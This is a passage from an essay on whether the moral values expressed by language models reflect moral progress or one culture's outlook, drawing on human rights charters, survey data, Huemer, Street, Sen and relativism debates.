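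The anthropologists later changed their position, and the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) committed the profession to defending human rights. The 2020 statement describes rights as "inherent in human existence" and earlier attempts to write them down as "culture-bound". Both claims can be true if the wording of a right comes from a particular culture but the reasons for the right do not depend on that culture. Mehta's amendment is an example, since the old wording reflected the habits of the people who wrote it and the reason for changing it did not depend on being Indian.

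### The Bangkok Declaration and "Asian values"

The dispute returned in 1993, when Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. The Independent reported that 49 countries took part, including Iraq, Syria, China and Burma, and that the Thai prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, said changes in practice must come "primarily from within". In the *Bangkok Declaration*, the governments reaffirmed their commitment to the Universal Declaration but called for applying rights with regard to national and regional differences in history, culture and religion. Wong (1993), in *Human rights*, called these qualifications "escape clauses" and objected to the view behind them that economic development had to come before rights.

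Asian campaigners did not share their governments' view. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) covers the declaration from a separate meeting that Asian non-governmental organizations held in Bangkok just before the governments met. The declaration described universal standards as rooted in many cultures and rejected cultural practices that violate rights, particularly those of women. The main division in Bangkok was therefore between governments and their critics, not between Asia and the West. In Vienna that June, the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) kept the reference to regional particularities but made protecting all human rights a duty of every state, whatever its cultural system.

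Defenders of the Bangkok position often appealed to "Asian values", which put order, family and duty to the state before individual freedom. In the best-known reply, *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the Indian economist Sen (1997) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman saying that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own", and argued that such statements describe the preferences of rulers rather than those of a continent. Asia holds most of the world's people and several of its major religions, so it has no single set of values. Confucius, whom those defenders often cite, also advised opposing a government that had lost its way, and Sen saw no reason to consider him more authoritarian than Plato or Augustine.

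In a later lecture in Delhi, which Rediff published, Sen accepted that the modern political form of these ideas came recently from the West. He was concerned with whether Western traditions had always contained them and others had not. One of his examples is the Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who fled persecution in the twelfth century and found safety in Cairo under the Muslim ruler Saladin. The example is more complicated than Sen made it, because the Almohads, who drove Maimonides' family out of Córdoba, were Muslims too. It still supports his argument, as evidence that one religious tradition could produce both persecution and tolerance.

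Sen's reply refutes the claim that Asian traditions as such conflict with human rights. It doesn't show that most people in Asia today accept every right in the Declaration, because old texts don't tell us what people believe now. A defender of obedience can also find plenty of support in Confucius. Martin, in *Asian Values, American Priorities*, reports that Sen also rejected the economic argument, finding that the claims of Asia's authoritarian rulers did not fit the region's economic record.

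### What the regional charters add

Zhou and colleagues consider their four documents fundamentally similar, and the documents do largely agree on slavery, torture and equality before the law. They differ more on the family. The African Charter gives everyone a duty to respect their parents at all times and support them in need, while the Universal Declaration has no such article. The Arab Charter declares men and women equal, but within limits that refer to Islamic law. ASEAN's declaration repeats the Bangkok formula about regional and national context. The University of Navarra's *The struggle for human rights in the Indo-Pacific* connects that approach with ASEAN's emphasis on state sovereignty.

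A woman whose father has told her to leave her job could cite the Universal Declaration, which includes the right to free choice of employment. Her father could cite the African Charter, which calls for respect for parents but does not mention obedience. A model that advised her to keep the job and speak to him courteously would therefore satisfy both documents.

The charters don't settle the questions on which models stand out most, since none of the four mentions abortion or sexual orientation. Since 1994, UN human rights bodies have interpreted the treaties as protecting gay people, but many governments that signed them reject this interpretation. A researcher who marks a model as right for always answering that homosexuality is justifiable is relying on one side's reading of the charters.

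### Governments that signed and people who agree

A government's decision to join a human rights treaty doesn't necessarily reflect its people's values. The United States signed the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980 but has never ratified it, although most Americans say that women should have equal rights. Tajikistan is a party to the same convention, but when the World Values Survey asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, half of the Tajik respondents chose an answer just short of "never justified".

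Zhou and colleagues' examples show a gap between the charters that states have joined and their citizens' views. For each flagged answer, they name the countries whose respondents were most and least likely to give it. Kenya, Zimbabwe, Jordan and Pakistan appear among the most likely, and New Zealand, Japan and Germany among the least. Kenya and Zimbabwe are parties to the African Charter, which commits states to ending discrimination against women, and Jordan is a party to the Arab Charter. Yet many of their citizens agree with statements that the assessors judged contrary to women's equality. Researchers could measure this gap properly by scoring every country's survey answers against the charters, using the same method as for the models. They could then see whether the answers of a model that violate few articles are close to those of a particular population or comply with the charters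 more than any population's do.

When a government endorses a right that most of its people reject, their disagreement doesn't by itself count against the right. Nagengast argues in *Women, Individual Rights and Cultural Relativity* that despotic states, politicians and patriarchs use respect for cultural difference to excuse abuses against women. A wife in Zimbabwe may need a right to equality most where her neighbours reject it, and a survey average would count her as one respondent among many. But if the right is valid even where most people disagree with it, its validity can't depend on how many governments signed the charter either, so someone who defends it to her husband will have to give him another reason.

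## The argument that agreement on liberal values is moral progress

One such reason comes from history. Many societies once accepted slavery, judicial torture and a husband's legal right to beat his wife, and most of them have since rejected all three. If people with different religions and pasts keep reaching the same conclusions, the conclusions may well be right, just as agreement among astronomers from many countries is a reason to believe them. Someone impressed by the moral answers of language models could extend this argument to the models:

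1. Over the past few centuries, many societies have moved towards liberal values.
2. They did so at least partly independently of one another.
3. The best explanation is that reflection and knowledge lead people to these values.
4. Capable language models arrive at the same values.
5. The models' agreement with liberal populations is therefore a sign of moral insight.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that liberal values have spread over human history because they are correct. Huemer is a moral realist: he thinks some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitude to them.

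Huemer defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting each individual's dignity, and opposing needless coercion and violence. Most conservatives and most socialists in today's democracies are liberals in that sense. People on both sides of the abortion debate appeal to equal dignity but disagree about whether a fetus has it. The definition does not include happiness or petition-signing, which count towards the self-expression end of the cultural map. Even if Huemer is right, his argument would support a model's rejection of slavery but not its left-wing lean or its place beside Finland on the map.

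### The trend and its reversals

Huemer's evidence covers several centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery, once legal in much of the world, is illegal everywhere. He also cites the decline of torture, votes for women, the end of legal racial segregation and the independence of the colonies. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

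Much of this evidence concerns laws and behaviour, which can change without a change in values. Opinion polls measure attitudes more directly, but they go back only to the 1930s. In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. About four in five disapproved, and by the late 1990s about four in five approved.

Liberal gains have also been reversed. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, then slipped to 68% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2025. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted more autocracies than democracies in 2024, for the first time in over twenty years. In Afghanistan, the Taliban closed secondary schools to girls in 2021, after two decades in which girls could attend.

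These setbacks are short compared with the centuries that Huemer describes, so he could treat them as interruptions. A 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev is a bigger problem for the idea of convergence. It used World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Values can diverge even if every country is becoming more liberal. If acceptance of divorce rises from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale in one country and from 3 to 4 in another, the gap between them doubles. Still, a widening gap is poor evidence that countries are converging on the same values.

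Huemer's choice of issues also matters, because his list consists of ones on which the liberal side has largely won. The trend toward liberal values is clearest for slavery, which no government now defends, and for torture, which many governments still practise but usually deny. Many people would also count the weakening of duties to parents, neighbours and the dead as a moral change, and a Confucian might call it a decline. Critics add that liberal societies may have their own moral blind spots.

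### How independently societies changed

Huemer charts the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but these decisions were not all independent, because Britain pressured several of the other countries. British warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850 to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the import of slaves the same year. The Sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 under the threat of a British blockade. European powers also cited the suppression of slavery as a reason for conquering Africa, as King Leopold II of Belgium did before he ran the Congo on forced labour.

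Huemer's argument still works if societies learned liberal values from one another. He compares ethics with science, where societies converge on a theory once they are exposed to it and to the evidence. Astronomers in Egypt and Venezuela agree about the age of the Earth, although neither country worked it out independently. On this view, why people accepted an idea matters more than how it reached them.

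It is hard to tell, however, whether people who met an idea through an empire accepted the reasons for it or gave in to the empire's power. Whether they kept the idea after the empire left is an imperfect test, because a society can keep an imported rule, liberal or illiberal, out of habit. Former colonies kept their bans on slavery, but many also kept the laws against sex between men that Britain had imposed. India's law dated from 1860 and applied to consenting adults until 2018. Defenders of such laws often present them as local tradition.

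Some older cases arose without any influence from modern Europe. Japan's imperial court, probably under Buddhist influence, carried out no executions for more than three centuries, then resumed them in 1156 during a civil conflict. This is evidence that societies can give up executions independently, but it counts against a steady trend.

Enslaved people provide the most widespread independent testimony against slavery. They ran away and rebelled even in societies that had no contact with Quakers. In ninth-century Iraq, enslaved Africans known as the Zanj fought the Abbasid caliphs for fourteen years. But objecting to one's own enslavement is different from objecting to slavery. The Zanj's leader promised them slaves of their own, and they enslaved captives. Enslaved people in many societies learned independently that slavery is terrible for the slave. The view that nobody should be enslaved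 is rarer, and one connected campaign did much to spread it worldwide.

### Reflection, wealth and safety

Huemer explains the trend through reformers. He thinks people have a limited ability to recognize moral truths, and that emotion, upbringing and self-interest often overwhelm it. Some people are less biased than others and notice a few of their society's errors, but hardly anyone can think far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Once toleration among believers was normal, reformers could see that the same reasons covered atheists. Reformers also tend to be more thoughtful than their opponents and more likely to hold influential positions, so their views spread.

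Influential people spread their mistakes in the same way. Many scientists, doctors and social reformers of the early twentieth century supported eugenics, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws they promoted. Later reformers rejected those laws, and Huemer can count that as the process correcting itself. But his mechanism works only if reformers are right more often than the people they displace, and a historian can check this only by deciding who was right.

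Huemer responds to the objection that any series of changes looks like progress to the people at the end of it. He argues that the changes in attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's rights fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each had a separate cause. If slavery ended because industry made it unprofitable, for example, something else must explain why torture lost support at about the same time. He challenges his opponents to find a single explanation that does not depend on liberal values being correct.

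The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, after whom the cultural map is named, offer one explanation of why societies become more liberal. People who grow up unsure of food and safety rely on their family, obey authority and distrust strangers. People who grow up safe take survival for granted and give more weight to choosing how to live. These priorities form early and change slowly, so a society's values shift some decades after it becomes rich, as older generations die. This account doesn't depend on whether the new values are better.

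The theory predicts reversals, and a large one followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Incomes and life expectancy fell sharply in Russia and several of its neighbours, and survey answers there moved towards the survival end of the map. The theory does not easily explain Kuwait and Qatar, which are rich and fairly traditional, or the United States, which is richer than most of Europe but more religious. Inglehart and Welzel reply that a society's religious heritage continues to influence its values as it grows rich, and that oil money alone does not create a modern workforce. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute.

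Huemer considers a genetic version of this idea, in which genes make people illiberal in scarcity and liberal in comfort. He sees no reason to believe it, because aristocrats were wealthy and secure yet oppressed everyone else, and humans have not lived in prosperous societies long enough to evolve a special response to prosperity.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell describe a mechanism that avoids both objections. They study "inclusivist" morality, which gives moral standing to people outside one's own group. In an earlier article, *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they propose that "exclusivist" morality is a flexible response to signs of threat from outsiders during a person's development. Evolution would then have needed to produce only a response to danger, which stays weak when there is no danger, much as skin doesn't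 grow calluses without friction. This also fits the aristocrats better, since a medieval nobleman had plenty of food but grew up expecting war with his neighbours.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusivist morality a luxury good, likely to be common and stable only in favourable conditions. Harsh conditions can erode it, and so can a widespread belief that such conditions have returned. A politician who persuades people that foreigners endanger them could therefore undo some of the progress, even if those people are as safe as before.

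Their theory does not require moral facts independent of human attitudes. Someone can call the widening of moral concern progress because frightened people reason badly about outsiders, or because people who have lived in a more inclusive society would not want to go back. Gibbard, reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, calls general progress over recent centuries vast, although his own theory holds that moral judgments express the norms people accept rather than report independent facts.

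Showing that people hold a value because they are safe does not by itself discredit the value. Sober drivers judge distances better than drunk ones, and their judgments are not arbitrary just because sobriety explains them. If fear makes people think foreigners are more wicked than they are, safety corrects an error. But wealth can also lead people to believe something because it is convenient. Where the state pays pensions, adult children can neglect their parents with little consequence, so people in rich countries would be likely to think of filial duty as optional whether or not it is. A survey that records the shift cannot distinguish these cases, so a defender of each value has to ask whether safety corrected a mistake or changed what people needed from one another.

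Neither explanation accounts for every case. Security fits the rise in acceptance of divorce and homosexuality since the Second World War but fits British abolitionism poorly. Around 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, when average life expectancy was under 40. Argument and testimony seem to have persuaded them. Huemer's account looks weaker for the end of empire. He attributes Britain's withdrawal to its conscience, but by 1947 the country was deeply in debt and facing mass resistance in India, and it went on to fight insurgents in Malaya and Kenya.

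### Evolution as a reason for doubt

A more general objection is that evolution has shaped human values too thoroughly for agreement among humans to be much evidence of moral truth. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, by the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), gives the standard version. Nearly everyone thinks that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that a good turn deserves one in return. Creatures with these tendencies left more descendants than others. On Street's account, natural selection acted on more basic tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and human moral judgments grew out of them rather than being inherited directly.

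She then asks how these evolutionary influences relate to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, most of our moral judgments are probably wrong, since the process that shaped them did not select for truth. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that ancestors who grasped moral truths had more surviving children because they grasped them. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation, since a parent who feeds its young will have more descendants whether or not feeding them is good.

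Huemer replies with a trilemma about liberal values in particular:

- Perhaps they have always helped people reproduce. Then it is a mystery why they became widespread so late, after hundreds of thousands of years.
- Perhaps they never have. Then evolution explains why people used to be illiberal, which Huemer is happy to accept, and leaves the rise of liberal values unexplained.
- Perhaps they help only in modern conditions. But American attitudes to racial segregation changed within a few decades, far too fast for genes, and there is no sign that racists began having fewer children.

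He adds that liberal values oppose the biases we would expect evolution and culture to produce, such as favouring one's own group. This suggests to him that reflection has overcome those biases.

The trilemma succeeds against anyone who thinks natural selection directly produced opposition to slavery, but Street's argument doesn't depend on that claim. She accepts that reflection has influenced human values, and argues that it can only test some value judgments against others. A woman who comes to care about strangers' children as much as her own has extended a concern that evolution gave her. If that concern has no connection with moral truth, applying it more evenly makes her values more consistent but doesn't make them true.

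Huemer answers that people recognize moral truths with the same capacity for abstract reasoning that they use in mathematics. Mathematical facts don't cause beliefs either, and people still know them. A critic can reply that evolution favoured correct arithmetic because it helped our ancestors survive, while correct ethics gave no comparable advantage. For example, an ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out was safer concluding that one was still inside. This doesn't settle the disagreement, but it weakens the support that a realist can draw from human agreement alone.

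Although a language model has no genes or children to favour, it learned to talk about right and wrong from text that evolved beings wrote. If evolution distorted what those people thought about family, punishment or strangers, the model learned the distortion too. Inglehart and Welzel's account also cannot apply to a model directly, because a model did not grow up safe. If it answers like people who did, the most likely explanation is that it learned from them.

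### Models as witnesses

Agreement between witnesses is strong evidence when their accounts are independent. If five strangers separately describe the same car leaving a robbery, the car was probably there, but if four of them had read the first one's statement in a newspaper, their accounts add almost nothing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe modern language models as "all closely related to one another", because developers train them on the web either directly or through the output of other models. The similarity between models that Mazeika and colleagues measured could therefore come from these shared sources, which would make it weak evidence for the values the models have in common.

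Bayes' rule shows how little such agreement adds. Suppose most of the text that a model learned from condemns some practice, and we want to know whether the condemnation is right after the model has agreed with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

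The first fraction on the right is the odds that the text is correct before we consult the model. The last is the model's rate of agreement when the text is correct divided by its rate when the text is wrong. Suppose we start out 80% confident that the text is correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the model agrees with its text 98% of the time when the text is correct and 90% of the time when it is wrong, the last fraction is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

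| What the models do | Confidence that the text is right |
|---|---|
| No model consulted | 80% |
| One model agrees | 81% |
| Twenty models agree, each making its own errors | 96% |
| Twenty models agree, all making the same errors | 81% |
| One model disagrees | 44% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever models rarely contradict their training text. Agreement changes our confidence very little, and agreement among more models helps only if they make mistakes independently. Disagreement changes it a lot, provided the model is more likely to contradict its text when the text is wrong. If it contradicted right and wrong texts equally often, disagreement would be uninformative too.

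So the claim that capable models "arrive at" liberal values is misleading. Most modern web text about slavery condemns it, and a model trained on that text starts with the view it is supposed to reach independently.

### Models that have read nothing recent

A capable model trained only on text from before 1900 would have to depart further from its training text to reach liberal views. That text would include John Stuart Mill's case for women's equality, published in 1869, but far more writing that assumed the opposite. If the model concluded that women should vote, it would have picked a minority view, perhaps because of the arguments. Homosexuality would be a harder test. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and should not be a crime. He did not dare to publish it, and it did not appear in print in the nineteenth century.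 A model that reached his conclusion from nineteenth-century text would be doing something close to what he did, working out a view that most of the available writing opposed.

Huemer thinks that even perceptive people move only a short distance from their culture. On his theory, such a model should therefore resemble Locke, slightly ahead of its time on some questions and typical of it on others, and should not hold the views of 2026. The revealing evidence would be the direction of its small departures and whether more capable models departed further in that direction.

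Researchers have begun to build models of roughly this kind. They have to train these models from scratch because, as *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports, telling a modern model to speak as someone from the past gives unconvincing results. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their model, TypewriterLM, with several others by asking each about historical events from before its cutoff date. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the year and some other accurate information.

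| Model | Period of its text | Parameters | Events recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |

None of the models with a nineteenth-century cutoff is capable enough for the thought experiment. Talkie comes closest, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment. The researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed the sentences with a verdict and a reason. The researchers then assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to one of the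 two models and had them predict its answers to four of the sentences. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those assigned to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5.

This is only indirect evidence about Talkie's values, because the participants may have reacted to its style as well as its verdicts. The researchers also chose the 12 sentences from about 420 candidates, looking for morally contested subjects, so the verdicts are not a fair sample of its views. They caution that such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. The written record is a biased sample of the past, and *Chronologic* (2026) adds that modelling old texts may not produce a model of how their writers thought. Still, the larger drop is what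 one would expect if Talkie's moral verdicts came mainly from its training text.

Someone who believes in moral insight could reply that GPT-5.5 is far more capable than Talkie, so better reasoning could explain any gap between their verdicts. Levine and colleagues, who built Talkie, also trained a model with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text, and compared it with Talkie on language, numeracy and general knowledge. Giving these two models the same moral questions would show how much of the gap comes from the training text, since they are the same size.

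Talkie may also have picked up later values, which would probably have made its verdicts more like those of a modern model and narrowed any gap. It knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, so some later text got into its training data. Its developers also used Anthropic's Claude to judge how well it followed instructions and to write practice conversations. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern wording out of TypewriterLM's post-training by building its answers from words in the historical sources, but they warn that later social values could have leaked in and would be hard to detect.

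*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) provides a little evidence about what extra capability does when the training text stays the same. It describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the 107-million-parameter version produced a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter version wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented numbers that contradicted each other. The larger model's style was more sophisticated, but its text was no less hostile. This is only one sample from each of two tiny models, and the prompt invited the subject. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

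Even a model's concept of progress depends on its training text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) mapped the associations of 50 words in a model of nineteenth-century writing. "Progress" fell near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it fell near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". Word associations are not moral judgments, but if asked whether the world had made moral progress, a Victorian model might well answer yes, with "progress" meaning the spread of empire.

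All these models except the Polish ones were trained on English text, and 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from a collection of Harvard Library books. Independence would be easier to test with text from a tradition that had little contact with European liberalism. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs. If a much more capable successor, trained only on such texts, produced stronger criticism of foot-binding or the sale of daughters than its sources contain, that would be far better evidence than the same criticism from another model trained on the web.

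### What the argument can still support

The historical argument remains fairly strong for a small group of values, such as opposition to slavery and torture. People subjected to these practices objected in many unconnected societies. Campaigners persuaded people who gained nothing by agreeing, and almost no government now defends either practice openly. Street's objection makes it doubtful that this history proves moral truths exist independently of all human attitudes. Buchanan and Powell's approach requires only that people who feel safe, know the facts and have heard from the victims reject these practices and do not want them back.

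A model that condemns slavery is therefore giving an answer with support far beyond one culture. That support comes from the people who worked the answer out and from those who suffered under slavery, and a model's agreement doesn't add to it. The support is a reason to trust the model's output on slavery, but not evidence that the model reasoned its way there. On premarital sex, filial duty or the proper size of the welfare state, even the argument from human agreement is weak, because societies have not converged and security explains much of the change in views.

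## The argument that it is one culture's outlook

People who call the models' values one culture's outlook usually start from contested subjects such as filial duty and premarital sex. When a model advises a grown daughter to follow her own judgment, they recognize the view of educated people in rich countries. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only a minority of humanity holds the values that models express.
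2. Models express those values because of whose text and ratings developers used in training.
3. Text and ratings from other people would have given models other values.
4. So the models' agreement on these values is no evidence that the values are right.

Some critics go on to conclude that the values are wrong, or right only for the people who hold them. These four steps alone don't establish either conclusion.

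### How far a country shares one outlook

The values that models express differ in how widely people share them. Most Tajik and Pakistani respondents gave the same answer as GPT-3.5 about wife-beating, or nearly the same, while most people in Jordan reject the models' acceptance of homosexuality. Treating the models' values as a single package obscures this difference.

The word "culture" causes another problem, because researchers often treat each country as one culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework to find out how much of the variation in values lies between countries. If σ_b² is the variance of the country averages and σ_w² is the variance among people in the same country, that share is

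$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

About 20% of the variation was between countries, and about 80% was among people in the same country. If the total variance on some scale is 1, country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and people within a country have one of about 0.89. Suppose one country's average is 0.45 above the middle and another's is 0.45 below it. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower country will outscore a random person from the higher one about 24% of the time.

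The 80% figure probably overstates the disagreement within countries on moral questions. Hofstede's questions concern work-related values, and countries are much further apart on subjects such as homosexuality. Careless answers also add more to the variation within countries than between them, because individual errors largely cancel out in a national average. That may be why Hofstede found that country of residence explained only 4.2% of the variance in answers to his questions.

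Other groupings can matter more than nationality. The political scientists Brian Silver and Kathleen Dowley compared ethnic groups on ten democratic values in 16 countries, using World Values Survey data from 1990 to 1993. The differences between ethnic groups in the same country were often far larger than the differences between countries.

Some values that people call Western are common everywhere. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three survey datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships as highly important. Only conformity seemed to be shared within cultures but not between them.

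This result narrows the dispute about the daughter and her father. Both probably value autonomy and family, but they disagree about which should give way when her plans conflict with his wishes. A survey with separate questions about each value can't show that disagreement.

### When a value's origin counts against it

Critics have good evidence that the models' values come from their training. According to The Jakarta Post, about 89.7% of the text that Meta used to train Llama 2 was in English, while Arabic, the world's fifth most spoken language, makes up less than 1% of large training datasets. Language alone can't explain the skew, since English text includes sermons, Victorian novels and Nigerian newspapers, which express different outlooks. But Dierking and colleagues trained the same models towards either end of several cultural dimensions, so different training would very likely have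 produced different values.

A model's views can depend on history and still be correct. A model trained only on text from before 1770 would explain fire by phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things released. Today's models mention oxygen because developers trained them on later text, but that is no reason to doubt that oxygen exists.

The origin of a belief undercuts it when the process that produced the belief would have done so whether or not it was true. A thermometer with its needle painted on at 20 degrees gives the same reading at any temperature, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how warm the room is. But it also gives no reason to think the room isn't at 20 degrees, and someone with a working thermometer can still find out.

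A model trained on today's web text would condemn slavery almost regardless of whether slavery was wrong, so the critics are nearly right that its condemnation is no evidence against slavery. But their argument doesn't weaken the reasons against slavery itself.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most philosophers accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. He later realized that at Harvard he would probably have learned to reject it. This didn't show that the distinction was mistaken, but it gave him a reason to be less sure of his judgment and to go over the arguments again.

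The people who wrote the models' training text could do the same with each of their values, such as the belief that people should marry for love. Young people who earned wages no longer had to wait for a share of the family's land, so they depended less on their parents' consent. The belief would probably have spread among them whether or not love matches turn out better. Someone who holds it only because everyone nearby does should look for other evidence, such as how couples fare in love matches and arranged marriages.

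The same test applies to the values that models contradict. A Jordanian who believes in obeying her father probably grew up among people who believed it, and she might have come to believe it whether or not obedience is a duty. If an ordinary upbringing is a reason to doubt someone's values, it applies to hers as much as to a Swede's, so the argument casts doubt on everyone's values rather than supporting local ones. She does have one advantage over a model, because she has seen families that kept this duty and families that neglected it. Experience could have changed her belief, while the model has learned about such families only from text.

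### Relativism and the dissenter

A critic who thinks liberal values are right only for liberal societies needs an argument for moral relativism. *Moral Relativism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. *Descriptive* relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. *Metaethical* relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions or practices of a group. Philosophers generally agree that disagreement between societies would not by itself establish metaethical relativism.

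One side of a moral disagreement may be mistaken, as the believers in phlogiston were. Societies may also apply the same value in different conditions. People who live with their ageing parents in a country without pensions, and people who pay taxes for pensions elsewhere, may both be looking after the old. In *Descriptive relativism*, David Wong (1998) gives the relativist's reply that such explanations don't cover disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. But even if no argument could settle those disputes, they might have answers that nobody knows.

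Relativism doesn't require models to withhold opinions either. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines *normative* relativism as the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. But if moral truth varies between societies, that view could be false in a society whose morality calls for converting its neighbours.

Wong, an American philosopher, defends a limited version that he calls *pluralistic relativism*. He argues that a morality must promote cooperation among partly selfish people and help individuals flourish. Any adequate morality will therefore include reciprocity and protect the close relationships in which people learn to act for themselves. More than one morality can meet these conditions. They often share the same values but rank them differently, with some putting family and community first and others individual rights. If Wong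 is right, a model's advice that the daughter should decide for herself reflects one of several true moralities, and the mistake would be to present that morality as the only true one.

Dissenters are a problem for any view that ties right and wrong to a society. In the early nineteenth century, the Chinese writer Li Ruzhen published a novel in which a merchant visits a country ruled by women. They choose him as a royal concubine, pierce his ears and bind his feet, and he weeps from the pain. Most of Li's compatriots approved of binding women's feet. If the accepted view in a society determines what is right there, Li's objection to foot-binding in China was mistaken until enough people there agreed with him.

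A relativist can reply that a society's deepest principles may condemn what most of its members accept. The Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that people receive their bodies from their parents and must not injure them, so Li had Chinese grounds for objecting. This reply doesn't help a dissenter who rejects those principles, and it doesn't settle whose agreement counts. In Li's China, the people with the most authority over the custom were not the ones whose feet it broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of why the authority should rest with the reasonable and well-informed members of one society rather than with all reasonable and well-informed people.

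Calling opposition to foot-binding "Western" therefore attributes Li's view to people he had never met. Model output that condemns the practice matches his view as well as that of nineteenth-century missionaries.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a different limit on moral judgment in his essay "The Truth in Relativism". He called a confrontation with another outlook *real* if we could adopt that outlook without losing our grip on reality, and *notional* if we know about the outlook but could not live by it. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust.

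The usual objection is that our inability to live by an outlook has no obvious bearing on whether it is unjust. Nobody today could adopt the outlook of a Roman slaveholder, but his slaves' suffering is still a reason to condemn it. Williams's view also does little to support critics of the models, because most users face real confrontations. For example, an Indonesian woman who asks whether to leave her parents for a job in another city could live either way.

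### What an ethic of autonomy leaves out

Other critics argue that liberal values cover only part of morality. The American anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared moral judgments in Hyde Park, a neighbourhood of Chicago, and Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India. They asked, among other things, whether a widow may eat fish and whether an eldest son may have his hair cut the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing immoral in either, while many people in Bhubaneswar considered them serious wrongs, not just breaches of local custom.

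Shweder concluded that people everywhere draw on three kinds of ethics, in different proportions:

- The ethic of *autonomy* concerns harm, rights, justice and personal freedom.
- The ethic of *community* concerns the duties that come with a person's place in a family or group, including deference to people of higher standing.
- The ethic of *divinity* concerns the sacred and the natural order, and whether conduct honours or degrades them.

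People outside the West also care about harm and fairness. A psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges reports that children in the United States, India, China, Turkey and Brazil all object to unfairness and to hurting others. The balance between the ethics varies with social status as well as country. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* describes a study by Haidt, Koller and Dias in which both Americans and people of high social status relied more on autonomy. The models' outlook may therefore reflect social class as much as region.

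Models strongly favour personal autonomy. In Jeripity Venkata's audit of personal advice, one of the two automated judges rated how strongly each reply favoured it, and the average was about 4.5 out of 5.

This can matter a good deal in a quarrel like that of the Indonesian man whom ChatGPT told to consider cutting off relatives. Suppose the quarrel is with an elder brother who borrows money without repaying it and insults him at family gatherings.

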